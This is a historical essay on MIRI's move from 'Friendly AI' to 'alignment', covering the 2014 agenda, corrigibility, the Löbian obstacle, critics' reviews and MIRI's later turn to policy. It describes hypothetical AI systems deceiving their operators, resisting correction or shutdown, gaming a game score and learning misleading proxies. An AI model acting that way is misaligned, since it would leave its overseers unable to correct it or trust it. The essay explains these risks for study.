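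MIRI had also done much of its work under the name "Friendly AI", a term with thirteen years of writing behind it. In late 2012 the institute had updated more than 120 pages of LessWrong's wiki, and its list of over forty recommended articles included one on Friendly artificial intelligence and none on alignment. In a note to his June 2013 post, Muehlhauser complained that colleagues who lacked a common vocabulary often spent the first hour of a conversation working out what the other person meant. He was praising the shared language that Beckstead and Bostrom had begun to supply, but renaming a field's central problem also makes some of its older work harder to find and understand.

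Corrigibility gave MIRI a better reason to use "alignment" than the silly sound of "Friendly". A Friendly AI had good goals and would keep them. *Corrigibility* considered a system whose makers had got its goals wrong and needed to change those goals. Such a system could be aligned with its programmers to the extent that it let them repair it, long before anyone could call it Friendly.

Yudkowsky and Soares never entirely gave up the word "friendly". In the same 2025 note in which they objected to "control", they described their aim as creating an AI that is "friendly from the start".

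## The 2014 agenda: "aligning superintelligence with human interests"

MIRI released its research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), on 23 December 2014. The agenda calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This is close to the institute's older definition of a Friendly AI as a system whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself. The larger differences are in how the agenda divides up the research and in the questions it leaves open.

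### Three challenges

Soares and Fallenstein began with reasons to expect trouble from a very capable system. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent system would have a reason to take resources that people are using. It would also have a reason to deceive its operators and to resist being changed, since a changed system might stop pursuing its original goal. None of this requires a human motive such as lust for power. Soares and Fallenstein also saw no reason to expect the system to be fair or compassionate, so they did not think it would share resources with people.

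The makers therefore face three challenges. They have to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, specify goals that are beneficial, and make sure the agent cooperates while they improve its design, because the first version will inevitably contain mistakes.

| Challenge | Part of the agenda | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable pursuit of the given goals | Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection |
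| Cooperation with programmers who correct the system | Error-tolerant agent designs | Corrigibility |
| Beneficial goals | The value learning problem | Value learning |

The agenda's definition of "aligned" includes reliability and beneficial goals but not cooperation. A system with mistaken goals is therefore not aligned, even if it willingly accepts correction. In the agenda, corrigibility is a way for programmers to arrive at an aligned system, so corrigibility explains less of the change from "Friendly AI" to "alignment" than the *Corrigibility* paper alone might suggest.

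Four of the six topics belong to the first challenge. Soares and Fallenstein chose them because that challenge offered the most questions researchers could already work on, though they still considered value learning vital. They also left out subjects others were studying, such as the formal verification of ordinary programs.

"Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" focused in particular on work that people could not safely leave to machines. The first smarter-than-human systems might do much of the later research themselves, and would have their own reasons to improve computer vision, for example. But if a system had an incentive to deceive its makers, they could not safely ask it how to remove that incentive.

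Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could justify enough confidence in such a system. They described an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program's design instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. A superintelligent system could find far stranger solutions after passing its tests.

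Soares and Fallenstein insisted on theory slightly less strongly in one version of the agenda than in another. In the PDF on MIRI's website, they wrote that it is "also important" to understand in theory why confidence in a system is justified. *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI's announcement of 23 December, quotes the passage with "also necessary" instead. A copy of the introduction that a supporter posted on another website on the day of the release also has "necessary", so "important" is probably a later revision. Even in the PDF, they called it "crucial that the theory come first" when mistakes could cost lives.

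Soares and Fallenstein wanted such a theory to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by working backwards through a tree of every possible continuation. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts are meant to approximate.

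### The six topics

Research on *realistic world models* concerns how a system can learn about a world that contains it. In the standard theory, which Ray Solomonoff began in 1964 and Marcus Hutter extended in 2000, the learner is separate from its environment and the two exchange only inputs and outputs. A real computer is part of the world it is learning about, and nobody had worked out what ideal learning would be for such a system. It is also difficult to define a goal that still applies when the system's model of the world changes. Suppose the makers want a lot of diamond and define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs a way to find the atoms in its new description, or it can't identify what it is supposed to make.

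*Decision theory* concerns what makes an action the best one available. A program's code and inputs determine what it will do, so to compare its options it must work out what would happen if it took actions it will not in fact take. Standard methods go wrong when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. They hold the copy's choice fixed while varying the program's own, and so recommend betrayal. Both programs then betray, although they were bound to make the same choice and would have done better by cooperating.

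*Logical uncertainty* is doubt about the consequences of things one already knows. Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine of chutes and levers works but not where a ball will come out, because following every step would take too long. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of doubt because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of each hypothesis it considers.

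*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a system more intelligent than oneself. Soares and Fallenstein thought programmers could use existing methods to check that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Checking an AI general in charge of a whole war would be much harder, because it could devise strategies nobody had anticipated. An AI that designs its own successor faces the same difficulty.

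The main example in the part on error tolerance is the shutdown problem, which is how to give an agent preferences that lead it to shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or stop anyone else from pressing it. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, had a partial solution in which the agent's preferences switch on demand and it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. Another approach was to build systems with a preference for having little effect on the world. This is hard to specify, since even a computer's memory is a physical object, and its answers influence the people who read them.

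The case for *value learning* is that nobody can write out everything people care about in a form a machine could use. A system might instead learn from examples, but examples can mislead it. If its makers label many scenes of happy people as good and many of suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. The system might then fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the system to notice that the examples did not distinguish dolls from people, and to ask its makers about the difference.

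Greater intelligence would not automatically solve this problem. People know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, a system could fully understand what its makers intended and have no motive to do it.

### The Löbian obstacle

The Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013, shows how one of these topics becomes a mathematical problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes it for a simple kind of agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component may suggest another action, but it must supply a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof contains any mistake.

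The programmers can trust this design if they believe that everything the agent's logical theory proves is true. The difficulty starts when the agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design, because it acts only on proofs and so has to prove that the successor is safe.

Let T be the theory that both agents use, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". *Löb's theorem* applies to any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and has a mechanical way of checking its proofs:

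If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. Now let G(a) mean "action a is at least as good as the successor's default action". The first agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its default action or take some action a for which it has a proof of G(a).
2. If it takes the default action, G(a) is true, because the default is as good as itself.
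3. If it takes another action, then □G(a) is true, since a proof exists.
4. To conclude that the action really is good, the first agent needs to get from □G(a) to G(a). It does not know which action the successor will choose, so T has to prove □G(a) → G(a) for every action that the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for an action only if it already proves G(a).
6. T would therefore have to prove that every available action, including the disastrous ones, is at least as good as the default. If T proves only true statements, this is possible only when the default is the worst option there is.

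So the first agent cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. One reader of the 2013 draft suggested that the agent need only check that its successor never acts without a proof of safety. But even after that check, the agent cannot infer that what the successor proves is true.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an assumption. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true. But if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" cannot lead to a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since assuming φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

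Halbach (2026) used a still simpler argument to show that a theory T cannot trust all its own proofs. It starts from a sentence γ that is equivalent to "T does not prove γ". By the meaning of γ, T proves that if it proves γ, then γ is false. If T also trusted its proofs, it would prove that if it proves γ, then γ is true. Together, these would let T prove that it does not prove γ. That statement is equivalent to γ, so T would also prove γ. T could then verify that it had proved γ, which contradicts its proof that it does not.

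The first agent could avoid the obstacle by predicting and checking every action its successor would take. But if it could do that, the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle*, after Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds something smarter than itself therefore has to rely on general facts about how its successor thinks. LessWrong's reference page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who could not foresee its moves but had good reason to believe it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched.

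Letting the agent simply trust its successor would create a different problem. Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a certain button at some point, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or prove that waiting longer is fine. Either way the button will eventually be pressed, so it can wait. Its future self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. Yudkowsky had named this the procrastination paradox. An agent subject to the Löbian obstacle cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button if that is its default action. A good solution has to let agents approve sensible rewrites without letting them put things off forever.

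Fallenstein and Soares described two partial solutions. One gives each successor a weaker theory, so an agent that starts seven steps above the weakest can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop. The other uses an endless series of theories, each of which lets the agent trust the next, so it can rewrite itself any number of times. But this trust covers only statements that a single counterexample would refute, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world".

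Nobody expected a real AI to base all its decisions on formal proofs. In the discussion of the 2013 draft, Yudkowsky argued that they were worth studying because risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through a hundred is only about 37%. A proof does not add to the risk in this way if its axioms are true. Using probabilities did not remove the logical difficulties. Fallenstein found that the probabilistic logic from the institute's November 2012 workshop was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

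The mathematical problem stayed the same while the name for the larger project changed. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, Yudkowsky posted the draft on 6 June 2013 as "OPFAI #2", the second item in a series on open problems in Friendly AI. In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares borrowed a description of the goal from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted AI that was probably beneficial and "almost certainly not destructive". That December, an agenda for aligned systems included the problem. The following month, MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a longer paper on Vingean reflection. The second sentence of the abstract in that announcement contains the phrase "aligned with human interests".

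Abram Demski, who had attended one of the 2013 workshops, later returned to the same question under the name "tiling". His *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

### "Aligned" beside "Friendly"

"Friendly AI" covered both good goals and the mechanisms for keeping them. Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" to cover both too, but separated them in their research programme. A researcher can study the Löbian obstacle or the search for diamond without deciding what a good goal would be. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that was "alignable in the first place", and left the choice of goals to the part on value learning. The separation suited MIRI's attempt to recruit mathematicians.

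They also left open whose interests should count. The title refers to human interests, but in the text they wrote that the system should act "according to the preferences of its operators", and in a footnote they added that the preferences might instead be those of all humans, or of all sapient creatures. They thought solving value learning would be important in any of these cases. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had answered more definitely that the wishes to be extrapolated were those of humanity.

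The agenda's definition of "aligned" doesn't quite match its work on value learning. A system that perfectly learned the preferences of cruel operators would solve the value learning problem as the agenda describes it, but would not be aligned, because its goals would not be beneficial. Soares and Fallenstein warned that total control of a superintelligence would give a few people unprecedented power. They wanted designers to consider systems that act in the interest of all humanity, or perhaps of all sentient life, but they largely set aside the philosophical questions this raised.

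*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed basing an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more. The agenda treats this as one possible addition to a system that has already learned what its operators want. Soares and Fallenstein credited the suggestion to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and did not cite Yudkowsky's paper. They thought the idea was still mostly philosophical, although Christiano had sketched a way to make it more precise.

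The new word probably did not cause these differences, since MIRI had put off questions about extrapolating human values in its April 2013 strategy, well before it changed terms. "Aligned" may have suited such a programme better because it sounds less like a claim to know what is good.

The change of vocabulary was nearly complete. In the PDF, "Friendly" and "Singularity" occur only in the reference list. "Friendly" is in the title of a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky. "Singularity" is in three entries: in the institute's former name, as the publisher of de Blanc's paper, and in the titles of Vinge's 1993 essay and the book containing Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter. The ideas behind "Singularity" are still in the text. Soares and Fallenstein discussed the intelligence explosion and credited it to I. J. Good, and Vinge's point about the limits of prediction is the basis of Vingean reflection.

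MIRI did not mention the change of term in its announcement. A newcomer to MIRI could have read the whole agenda without learning that the institute had recently called its subject Friendly AI. Experienced readers treated the two names as equivalent. In 2016, Open Philanthropy described even MIRI's writing from 2001 as being about "the value alignment problem", though Yudkowsky called the subject Friendly AI at the time.

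### Is it general AI theory?

Soares and Fallenstein knew that some people thought the agenda sounded like general AI research. They accepted that a better theory of decisions, or of reasoning with limited computing power, could help anybody build an intelligent machine, whether or not they cared about safety. But they replied that such theories would make it "drastically easier" to design aligned systems in particular, while people might well build powerful systems without them. For example, the standard methods that fail against an exact copy could still be good enough for a smarter-than-human machine.

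The disagreement is about whether the theory would do more for safety or for building powerful systems. If developers can build powerful systems by trial and error but cannot make them reliable that way, the theory mainly helps with safety. If a lack of theory also holds back powerful systems, solving these problems could bring the danger closer. Soares and Fallenstein argued for the first view mostly by analogy and did not estimate how much their research might speed up AI. Karnofsky had already worried in 2012 that the institute's work could make a catastrophe more likely.

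A reader had raised a related doubt about the 2013 draft. He pointed out that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. He asked why people would learn more about a real AI by studying an agent that searches for proofs than by studying these models. Someone answered that no one could yet prove that any kind of self-modifying system would keep a desired property, so a proof for even one kind would be progress. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that MIRI had chosen the right model.

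### Can theory come before the machines?

Several readers doubted that anyone could develop a theory of safety before capable systems existed to study. When MIRI published the agenda, one of them wrote in an online discussion that safety and capability would have to develop together. In his experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. A defender of the agenda, evidently one of its authors, agreed that a prototype would help. But no prototype of a generally intelligent system existed, and he thought it imprudent to wait for one.

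Another reader compared AI to bridges and aircraft. Engineers knew basic physics but still needed experiments, because they could not derive the behavior of materials and air flow from theory. The defender answered that nobody should try to build the Golden Gate Bridge without understanding the relevant physics. He thought AI needed both theory and experiment, but that existing programs were too far from general intelligence for experiments on them to be very useful later.

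The same reader also questioned a more basic assumption. Soares and Fallenstein assumed that practical methods approximate some ideal form of reasoning, as chess programs approximate a search of the full game tree. He saw no evidence that intelligence works this way. The human brain, the only example of general intelligence, seemed to him a collection of learned shortcuts that keep changing. It has no formal theory of counterfactuals or of learning about a world that contains it. If its goals drift as it learns, a human-like intelligence with permanently reliable goals might be a contradiction in terms.

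The defender accepted most of this description of the brain but not the conclusion. He argued that anyone who understood how to build a general intelligence on a limited computer should also be able to explain how to build one on an unlimited computer, which is an easier problem. He had not seen an answer that would work reliably. Evolution had produced intelligence without a theory, but that was little comfort to him, because people who copied its method might build a powerful AI and have no control over its goals.

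He doubted that bigger databases of common sense or deeper neural networks would be enough to produce general intelligence. AI has since advanced a long way with deeper neural networks, so the objection that progress would come from practice looks stronger than it did in 2014. But Soares and Fallenstein had warned that developers might build smarter-than-human systems "that work for reasons we don't quite understand". Progress by trial and error makes that warning more relevant, even if it makes their proposed remedy less likely to be ready in time.

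*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* also gave a more general answer to the objection that the work might prove irrelevant. It argued that all research done in advance carries that risk, but that it is wiser to begin while there are visible open questions than to develop the whole theory at the last minute. This is a good reason to work on safety early, but a weaker reason to choose these six topics, since any other early research would have the same advantage.

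### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy concluded in 2016 that MIRI had made limited progress and, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might fund. Its technical advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if developers produced AI with transformative effects within the next twenty years using deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

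Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, Daniel Dewey, spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. The four technical advisers included Amodei and Steinhardt, who had doubted MIRI's strategy in 2013, and Christiano, who had helped develop some of its early results. Christiano had thought about these subjects the longest and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy was uncertain partly because it thought he might simply understand the problem better than the others.

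The five papers under review covered only part of the agenda. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the fifth concerned systems that reason about computations like their own, and none dealt with corrigibility or value learning. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff's work, so the review was a poor test of MIRI's earlier work on the Löbian obstacle. The doubts about relevance applied more widely, because Dewey and the advisers considered the agenda's research direction as well as the individual papers.

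In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher explained why the institute used logic even though practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on it. Any general intelligence would have to reason under uncertainty without being able to work out all the consequences of what it knew. The researcher expected a theory of such reasoning to help people design systems whose thinking they could understand. Soares and Fallenstein had made the same argument with chess, and the advisers had already heard it.

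Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's way of communicating about value alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that others were reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It did not say when these reactions occurred, and some may have been to MIRI's older writing. But in 2016 it still expected more harm of this kind, more than three years after MIRI had chosen a neutral name and well over a year after it had stopped calling its subject "Friendly AI".

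## What became of the new labels after 2014

In July 2016, after about nineteen months, MIRI renamed its 2014 agenda "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", removing the word "superintelligence" from the title. MIRI has kept its own name since 2013. It had hoped the name would attract researchers to work on mathematics, but by 2025 it was doing little of that work.

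### A second title for the agenda

MIRI needed a new title because it had begun a second agenda. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would work mainly on "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems" for at least the next year. In machine learning, programs learn from examples or rewards instead of following rules written by people. The 2014 agenda made no assumptions about when powerful AI would arrive or how it would work. Taylor and her colleagues asked what would happen if techniques like those already in use produced AI with the breadth of human ability. Slides for a MIRI workshop that August added the assumption that this might happen within twenty years. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the 2014 agenda was least likely to help in that case.

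In a note added to its 2014 announcement on 15 July, MIRI said the older report would appear in a Springer book in 2017, under a new title meant to distinguish the report from the new agenda. The new title dropped the word "superintelligence". The book was called *The Technological Singularity*, and so used the word "singularity", which the institute had sold.

In its July note, MIRI still called the new agenda "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". When it published the agenda twelve days later, it had dropped "Value" from the title. MIRI did not explain the change, but it fits Bensinger's later account of why the institute preferred plain "alignment". MIRI was therefore still using Russell's longer phrase, "value alignment", a year and a half after its first agenda had defined "aligned".

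MIRI's stated reason for retitling the 2014 agenda explains only part of the new title. "Agent foundations" distinguishes the older agenda, since MIRI used the phrase for basic concepts and theory that engineers might later need. But replacing "Superintelligence" with "Machine Intelligence" does not distinguish the two agendas, because both were about systems more capable than people. MIRI may have thought the milder term would suit the machine-learning researchers it now hoped to collaborate with, but this is a guess, and the new wording also matches the institute's name.

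Soares and Fallenstein revised the text as well as the title:

| Passage | Under the old title | Under the new title |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "Barring catastrophe", progress will one day lead to AI at or above human level | AI will eventually surpass human reasoning if progress "continues unabated" |
| Definition of "aligned" | A smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals | The same, with a footnote about other sentient beings |
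| The kind of design needed | One that is "alignable in the first place" | One that "can at least be aligned with some end goal" |
| Heading of the part on goals | The Value Learning Problem | Value Specification |
| Effect of theory on designing aligned systems | "drastically easier" | "markedly easier" |

Most of these changes make the claims more cautious, and none moves the subject away from superintelligence. In the retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein still wrote of "superintelligence alignment" and ended by calling for work on it as soon as possible. In a new footnote, they suggested that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, because they did not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines. They still kept "human interests" in the title.

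The phrase "aligned with some end goal" matters more to the word's later history. Under the agenda's definition, a system with harmful goals cannot be aligned, but in the revised passage a system can be aligned with any goal, and its makers have to choose a good one separately. The same report therefore uses the word in two senses, and the looser one is easier to apply to ordinary software.

The old title was still in use in July 2017, when the Future of Life Institute published an article about Fallenstein's research under the heading *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*. "Agent foundations" caught on more as a nickname than as a title. By August 2016 MIRI was using it for the whole 2014 agenda, and in 2024 it described its work since 2013 as "Agent Foundations research", although the term dates from 2016.

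### The institute's name and its later work

MIRI had wanted a name that would still fit if its activities changed. At first, only the kind of research it did changed. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to new alignment projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, while supporting its earlier research on a smaller scale.

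The larger change came in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who had helped run operations in 2013 and was now chief executive, explained it in a strategy statement at the start of 2024 (MIRI 2024). The institute would try to secure an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would explain its views to a broad audience to support that aim. It would continue some research, probably as a lower priority.

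Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, and in a poll that autumn the median MIRI researcher expected AI of human-level generality in nine years. MIRI had also become more hopeful about governments. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium had been *Time* magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of several AI companies had signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

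This reversed MIRI's 2013 retreat from public outreach. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was worse. In the communications strategy it published that May, MIRI stated its objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that development of the most advanced AI systems should stop everywhere.

Some people thought the institute was leaving the work it did best. In a footnote to Bourgon's statement, his colleague Lisa Thiergart argued that in the medium and long term, MIRI's greater advantage was in research. She wanted more experimental work and technical arguments aimed at regulators, their scientific advisers and the people who run AI laboratories. She expected this to achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. A LessWrong reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original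 approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. He pointed out that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, and that progress came quickly once somebody gave up the wrong idea.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were mostly pleased, but one asked how confident MIRI was that "a foundational research org" could make a difference in policy. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical research.

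MIRI was slow to stop calling itself a research organisation. It described itself as a "research nonprofit" in its 2017 appeal to donors, and the phrase "foundational mathematical research" was still on its home page in January 2021. It called itself a "nonprofit research organization" in its update for the end of 2024, nearly a year after Bourgon's statement. In December 2025 MIRI (2025) called itself simply a nonprofit that aimed to help humanity make "smart and sober decisions" about smarter-than-human AI. It had about seven people working full time on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a separate governance team. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

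MIRI still uses the label "research" in its accounts, but for different work. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, and it counted most of its governance work as research. The governance team studies questions such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, and it has helped to draft an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. This is research in the ordinary sense, but it is very different from what mathematicians came to MIRI's workshops to study in 2013. Someone unfamiliar with the institute would be unlikely to guess from its name that it wants governments to prevent people from building smarter machines.

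The institute's best-known product is now a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. By MIRI's account, the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and interviews with the two men drew millions of views. Journalists were divided, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but it thought it was too early for an overall verdict. MIRI is not a neutral judge of the book's influence, but it had no reason to invent the division among reviewers.

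Donors have accepted MIRI's shift to communications and governance. MIRI did not know how many of its old supporters would pay for this work before its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million, 62% of it from returning donors. A matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, against a target of $6 million. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

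The recent work MIRI listed in 2026 would have been unusual for a mathematics institute. Its writers and analysts had started AI StopWatch, an AI news channel. The institute had also published policy memos, including one that collected statements by Chinese officials in favour of international cooperation, and was giving away a thousand electronic copies of the book.

So the general name worked as MIRI had intended. A name taken from the 2014 agenda would have needed replacing by 2024 at the latest. Bourgon argued much the same for the whole organisation, writing that it should build as little as possible into its identity so that it could drop any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. MIRI has used other titles for its public warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its warning outright, while "AI StopWatch" hints at one.

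### "Aligned" below the level of superintelligence

The 2014 definition of "aligned" applied only to smarter-than-human systems, but other researchers were not bound by that limit. According to the abstract of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), any autonomous system must align its values with those of the people around it to be helpful and pose no unwarranted risks. The paper models "the value alignment problem" as a game between a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to what the person wants, which the robot does not know at first and has to learn. The game does not require the robot to be smarter than the person.

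MIRI had begun to loosen its own usage by the same summer. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how designers could keep the behaviour of learning systems "aligned with the interests of the operators" as those systems became more intelligent. Several of their examples involved very modest programs. A program that learns to play a video game by maximising its score may find a glitch that gives it points and stop playing the way its programmers wanted. They also retold an old story about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It performed very well, but researchers then noticed that it had learned to recognise brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud.

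Taylor and colleagues preserved much of the older meaning by requiring that a solution work for systems far more capable than any that existed. They studied weak systems to help with stronger ones, so they rejected methods that work only if a system doesn't know a fact it could discover or doesn't think of a particular strategy. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) introduced the subject to an audience at Google and still specified "aligning smarter-than-human AI".

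By 2026 AI companies were using "misalignment" for faults in models they had already built. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #177 Part 2*, headed one item "Anthropic Surveys Things It Calls Misalignment" and added that the terms were debatable. Twelve issues later, in *AI #189*, he noted that OpenAI had released more "misalignment reports". These reports must have been about existing systems, whereas the 2014 agenda was about hypothetical machines. Newsletter headings are slight evidence of exactly what either company means by the word, but they show that this use had become routine.

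The July issue also has a heading for the older problem, "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult". Under MIRI's definition, the words "Smarter Than Human" would be redundant. MIRI has had to add similar qualifiers itself. In 2025 it described its contribution to European rules as an effort to make them relevant to "misalignment risks from advanced AI".

### MIRI's response

In its strategy statements of 2024 and 2025, MIRI criticized alignment researchers' work but not their use of the word "alignment". Bourgon wrote that the field had mostly worked on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties" or had assumed those difficulties away. He still called it "the AI alignment field", and he included MIRI among those who had made too little progress. Yudkowsky and Soares had done the most to establish alignment as a problem, but according to a note in the same statement, both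 believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make humans smarter.

MIRI also relies less on the word "alignment" now. Its 2025 appeal to donors mentions alignment or misalignment only twice, while "superintelligence", which MIRI had taken out of the agenda's title in 2016, appears throughout. The change probably has more to do with MIRI's new audience than with a protest against the wider use of "alignment". Politicians can understand a warning about machines smarter than people without knowing any theory, but they still need "alignment" explained to them.

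The difference in meaning has practical consequences for MIRI because its case for government action rests partly on the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time. In the discussion under Bourgon's statement, one reader worried that researchers might make progress over the next few years, or something most people couldn't tell from progress. An institute that had told everyone "alignment is hard" could then lose its credibility and be unable to switch to other arguments. Someone else replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it proved wrong. A person who evidently spoke for the institute agreed. He said MIRI also used other arguments, but admitted that he would be much less eager for government intervention if he expected a solution in time.

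A company that makes its chatbot more honest or obedient has improved the chatbot's alignment in the wide sense, but may have done nothing to ensure that a superintelligence would let people correct it. People who mistake such improvements for progress on controlling a superintelligence will think MIRI's warnings are out of date, even if MIRI is right about that problem.

### Is the wider use a mistake?

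There is a good case for applying the word to ordinary systems. Russell's phrase "value alignment" never carried MIRI's restriction, so people who use it this way can claim to be following the source from which MIRI probably took the word. The video-game program and the superintelligence of the 2014 agenda also fail for the same reason, since both pursue the goal their makers wrote down at the expense of the one their makers had in mind. It would be strange to name this fault differently depending on how capable the system is, particularly as systems improve gradually and it may be impossible to say exactly when one became smarter than people. Researchers can also observe and correct the fault in existing systems, but not in a machine that exists only in theory.

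The best argument for caution came from Taylor and her colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that if a method of aligning systems does not keep working as they become more intelligent, a gap will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. A model can be aligned in the wide sense of the word because it is not yet intelligent enough to find the loophole. Similarly, the tank network passed its tests as long as the weather in the photographs stayed the same.
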